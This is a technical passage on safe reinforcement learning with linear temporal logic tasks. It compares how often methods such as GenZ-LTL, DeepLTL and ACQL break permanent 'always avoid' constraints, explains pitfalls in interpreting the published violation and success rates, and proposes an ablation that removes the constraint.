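Every prohibition in those finite formulas expires when the agent reaches some goal. Only the six endless formulas contain a permanent G ¬d. For these, Guo and colleagues ran each policy for ten times the training length (750 steps in LetterWorld and 10,000 in ZoneEnv) and counted a run as a violation if it ever broke the G ¬ part. This comparison doesn't include RAD-embeddings or LTL2Action.

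| Formula | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LetterWorld* | | | |
| GF(e ∧ (¬a U f)) ∧ G ¬(c ∨ d) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c ∧ G ¬(e ∨ f ∨ i) | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GF c ∧ GF a ∧ GF(e ∧ (¬f U g)) ∧ GF k ∧ G ¬(i ∨ j) | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| *ZoneEnv* | | | |
| GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GF blue ∧ GF yellow ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬magenta | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
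| FG yellow ∧ G ¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

These are the most direct published figures on whether an "always avoid" clause still holds after a task is split into subtasks. DeepLTL's violation rates on finite tasks were mostly a few percent, but it breaks an "always avoid" clause in more than a third of the long ZoneEnv patrols. The last formula has lower rates, probably because the robot only has to reach yellow and stay there, so it soon stops travelling past forbidden regions.

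A rate for an endless task also depends on when the experimenter stops the run. Suppose that in every cycle of a patrol, the robot breaks the ban with probability at least p > 0, regardless of what happened before. The probability that it completes n cycles without a violation is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 0 as n grows, so the robot eventually breaks the ban with probability 1.

This argument fails only if the risk shrinks quickly enough from cycle to cycle. If the risk in cycle k were 1/(k + 1)², for example, the robot would have a 50% chance of never breaking the ban. But a policy that has stopped learning doesn't get safer as it runs. In an environment with finitely many states, the agent either breaks the ban at some point or settles into a set of states that it never leaves and that contains nothing forbidden. The probability of satisfying G ¬d is the probability of reaching such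 a set without a violation on the way.

On a floor where every route between the two goals carries some risk of slipping onto a decoration, a robot that patrols forever will eventually slip, so every patrolling policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. Guo and colleagues define the aim of training as maximising this probability, which is the same here for a careful patrol and a reckless one. The number of cycles before the first violation can be used to distinguish them.

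The table gives a rough estimate of that number. On the patrol between blue and green, GenZ-LTL completed about 55 cycles on average in runs without violations, and DeepLTL about 30. If the risk is the same in every cycle, GenZ-LTL's violation rate of 0.07 is about 0.13% per cycle, and DeepLTL's 0.39 is about 1.6%. GenZ-LTL would then have a 50% chance of a violation within about 530 cycles, and DeepLTL within about 42. DeepLTL's violation rate is about twelve times GenZ-LTL's per cycle but less than six times in the table, because GenZ-LTL also completes more cycles in the same number of steps. In runs ten times longer than these, GenZ-LTL's violation rate would be about 52%.

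That extrapolation could be too pessimistic. The regions are placed randomly, so the 7% might come from a few awkward maps while the robot is entirely safe on the others, in which case the rate would level off. Plotting the share of runs without a violation against time would settle this, because the curve would flatten if a few maps were responsible but keep falling by the same proportion if the risk were constant.

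### Success rates without violation rates

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* compares its method with LOF and with CRM, the reward-machine learner that keeps the whole product, here with reward shaping. It reports only success, as the share of runs that satisfy the whole formula for 1,000 steps. For the patrol, a run counts if it is never unsafe and completes at least one loop. Each figure comes from 80 runs, 16 for each of five seeds. These are the results for the simplest of its three simulated robots, a point that moves on a plane, where g₁ and g₂ are goals and o is a forbidden region:

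| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁, then g₂ | 83.8% | 98.8% | 0% |
| g₁ and g₂ in either order | 98.8% | 100% | 61.3% |
| g₁, never o | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| no o until g₁, then g₂ | 60.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| patrol g₁ and g₂, never o | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |

LOF's success rate falls from almost 100% to 0% when the task contains a prohibition. The pattern is nearly the same for the other two robots, a quadcopter and a four-legged walker, on which LOF succeeds 15% and 8.8% of the time, respectively, when the task has one goal and a permanent ban. Since LOF can reach goals and the simulator has no physical obstacles in these tests, the failures must come from the prohibition, which exists only in the formula.

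The paper concludes that LOF's penalty of 1,000 per forbidden step doesn't reliably keep the agent out of the region. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if the penalty had driven the agent away from the goal altogether. The paper's other measure, the number of steps spent near the final goal, can't distinguish these explanations. It is 0 for an agent that never arrives and also for one that has broken the ban, because the automaton then stays in its failure state and gives no reward. The table shows even less about how CRM handles prohibitions, because CRM also fails the first task, which has none.

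In another of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot arm was trained to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table, and it succeeded in all 16 test runs. With only 16 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 83%, at 95% confidence.

### Tests of foresight

GenZ-LTL's own test environments have no dead ends like the locked room, but Jackermeier and colleagues built one with a dead end. In their version of ZoneEnv, all green regions disappear for the rest of the run once the robot enters a purple one. They compared StructLTL, their own look-ahead method, with GenZ-LTL, DeepLTL and LTL2Action. Each success rate is an average over ten seeds, with 512 runs per seed.

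On F purple ∧ F green, the agent has to visit green first. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, DeepLTL in 90% and GenZ-LTL in 51%. GenZ-LTL's rate is about what an agent would get by choosing the order at random. These results support the idea that looking ahead matters when subtasks can make later ones impossible.

The formula contains no prohibition, so this result does not measure how often prohibitions are broken, and every failure belongs to the "other" category. The closest formula with a prohibition is ¬red U (yellow ∧ F green) ∧ F purple, where the success rates were 84%, 58% and 25% in the same order. A failed run there may have entered red too early or lost its green regions, and the success rate does not distinguish the two.

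Jackermeier and colleagues plot violation rates over the course of training, averaged over the tasks that a run can violate, and describe StructLTL's rates as generally lower than the baselines'. Only three of their eighteen endless formulas contain a permanent "always not". The result for those three is the average number of accepting cycles completed in 1,000 steps, which depends on both safety and speed.

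Both groups compared their own methods with others' work. Guo and colleagues developed GenZ-LTL, while Jackermeier and Abate developed DeepLTL and StructLTL. In both papers, GenZ-LTL outperforms DeepLTL on finite tasks where the order of purple and green matters little. On the five such tasks in Jackermeier and colleagues' runs, GenZ-LTL averaged a success rate of 0.96, the same as StructLTL, against 0.92 for DeepLTL.

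### Changing only the treatment of the ban

GenZ-LTL differs from DeepLTL in its constraint, its simplified observations, its training tasks and the number of subgoals its policy receives. Any of these differences could explain a lower violation rate. Isolating the effect of the constraint requires an ablation that changes only the constraint.

The closest experiment is the sum-of-costs ablation in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, where success on tasks with a ban fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. Both versions contain the ban, so the experiment shows that the form of the constraint matters a great deal, at least for success. In the paper's main results, the full method averages 87.5% on the same robots and tasks, 12 points higher than in the ablation. That is a large difference for one method, but small compared with the 71-point gap between the two forms of the constraint.

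Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on maps where the region to avoid always lies between the robot and its goal, so taking the direct route violates the requirement. They compared the full method, a version without the simplified observations, and DeepLTL. Both versions of GenZ-LTL keep the constraint and were safer than DeepLTL, a result Guo and colleagues attribute to the constraint. But DeepLTL is also trained differently, and no version removes only the constraint.

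Jackermeier and colleagues also ran GenZ-LTL without the simplified observations but with the constraint still in place. Its average success on the five tasks where order matters little fell from 0.96 to 0.91, level with DeepLTL. This suggests that much of GenZ-LTL's lead in success comes from the simpler observations. The constraint may still account for its lower rate of violations, which these figures don't measure.

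A simple ablation would train the same model with and without a penalty for violations. The version of structured LTL that Jackermeier and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop describes training with a positive reward for reaching accepting automaton states and 0 otherwise, even for violations. The 2026 version gives −1 for a violation. Comparing the published results wouldn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the encoder and training tasks also changed.

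### Other ways to misread a result

Some plots don't show whether the agent obeyed the prohibition. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that the curves for R-AVI, one of the baselines in the DiRL paper, count only whether the agent reaches the final goal. An agent that crossed the obstacle on the way would score as well as one that went round it. For their comparison, Leahy and colleagues give only pictures of single trajectories, with no rates of any kind.

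In other benchmarks, the environment ends the episode at a violation, as it does for lava in the tests of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, so a low violation rate doesn't show that the decomposition preserved the "always avoid" clause. Ending the episode also limits each run to one violation, so an agent that would have broken ten decorations gets the same violation count as one that would have broken a single decoration.

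Test sets often mix tasks that have a prohibition with tasks that don't. Guo and colleagues test chains of up to twelve goals with nothing to avoid, and Jackermeier and colleagues test nested chains of the same depth. These are fair tests of whether a method can handle long tasks, but including them in an average violation rate only lowers it, because they have no prohibition to violate.

Results also depend on how a policy chooses its actions at test time. A policy assigns a probability to each action, and the experimenter can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most typical action. Guo and colleagues always take the most typical action. When they let DeepLTL sample its actions in LetterWorld, as in its original paper, its success and violation rates both rose. Jackermeier and colleagues describe sampling actions at test time, so violation rates from the two papers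 aren't directly comparable.

Finally, every one of these rates counts only the violations that the labelling function detects.

### Removing the clause

A designer who has split a task can test whether the prohibition does anything by taking it out:

1. Choose maps where the shortest route to each goal crosses something forbidden but a clean detour exists. Make sure that the environment neither blocks the forbidden cells nor ends the episode there.
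2. Train the method as designed. Then train it again with the same seeds and the same number of steps, but without the clause. In DiRL this means deleting "ensuring ¬d", in LOF setting the penalty to 0, and in GenZ-LTL emptying the avoid set.
3. Test both versions against the original formula. Use a separate program that reads the labels at every step, including the steps after the last goal, because the automaton of the second version has no failure state.
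4. Compare the violation rates seed by seed, with the success and "other" rates beside them.

If the agent breaks decorations in 40% of runs without the "always avoid" clause and in 2% with it, the clause reaches the learner and changes its behaviour. If both rates are near 40%, the clause is missing from the subtasks or has no consequence in training. If both are near 2%, the maps give the agent too little reason to break decorations, or something other than the clause keeps it away from them.

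Recording the automaton state and the number of steps since the last handover helps explain the remaining violations. Violations soon after a handover suggest that the previous subtask ended in a bad state. The designer can check this by running the later subtask's policy, unchanged, from randomly chosen permitted states. If the violations disappear, the later policy was sound and the previous subtask needs the repair.
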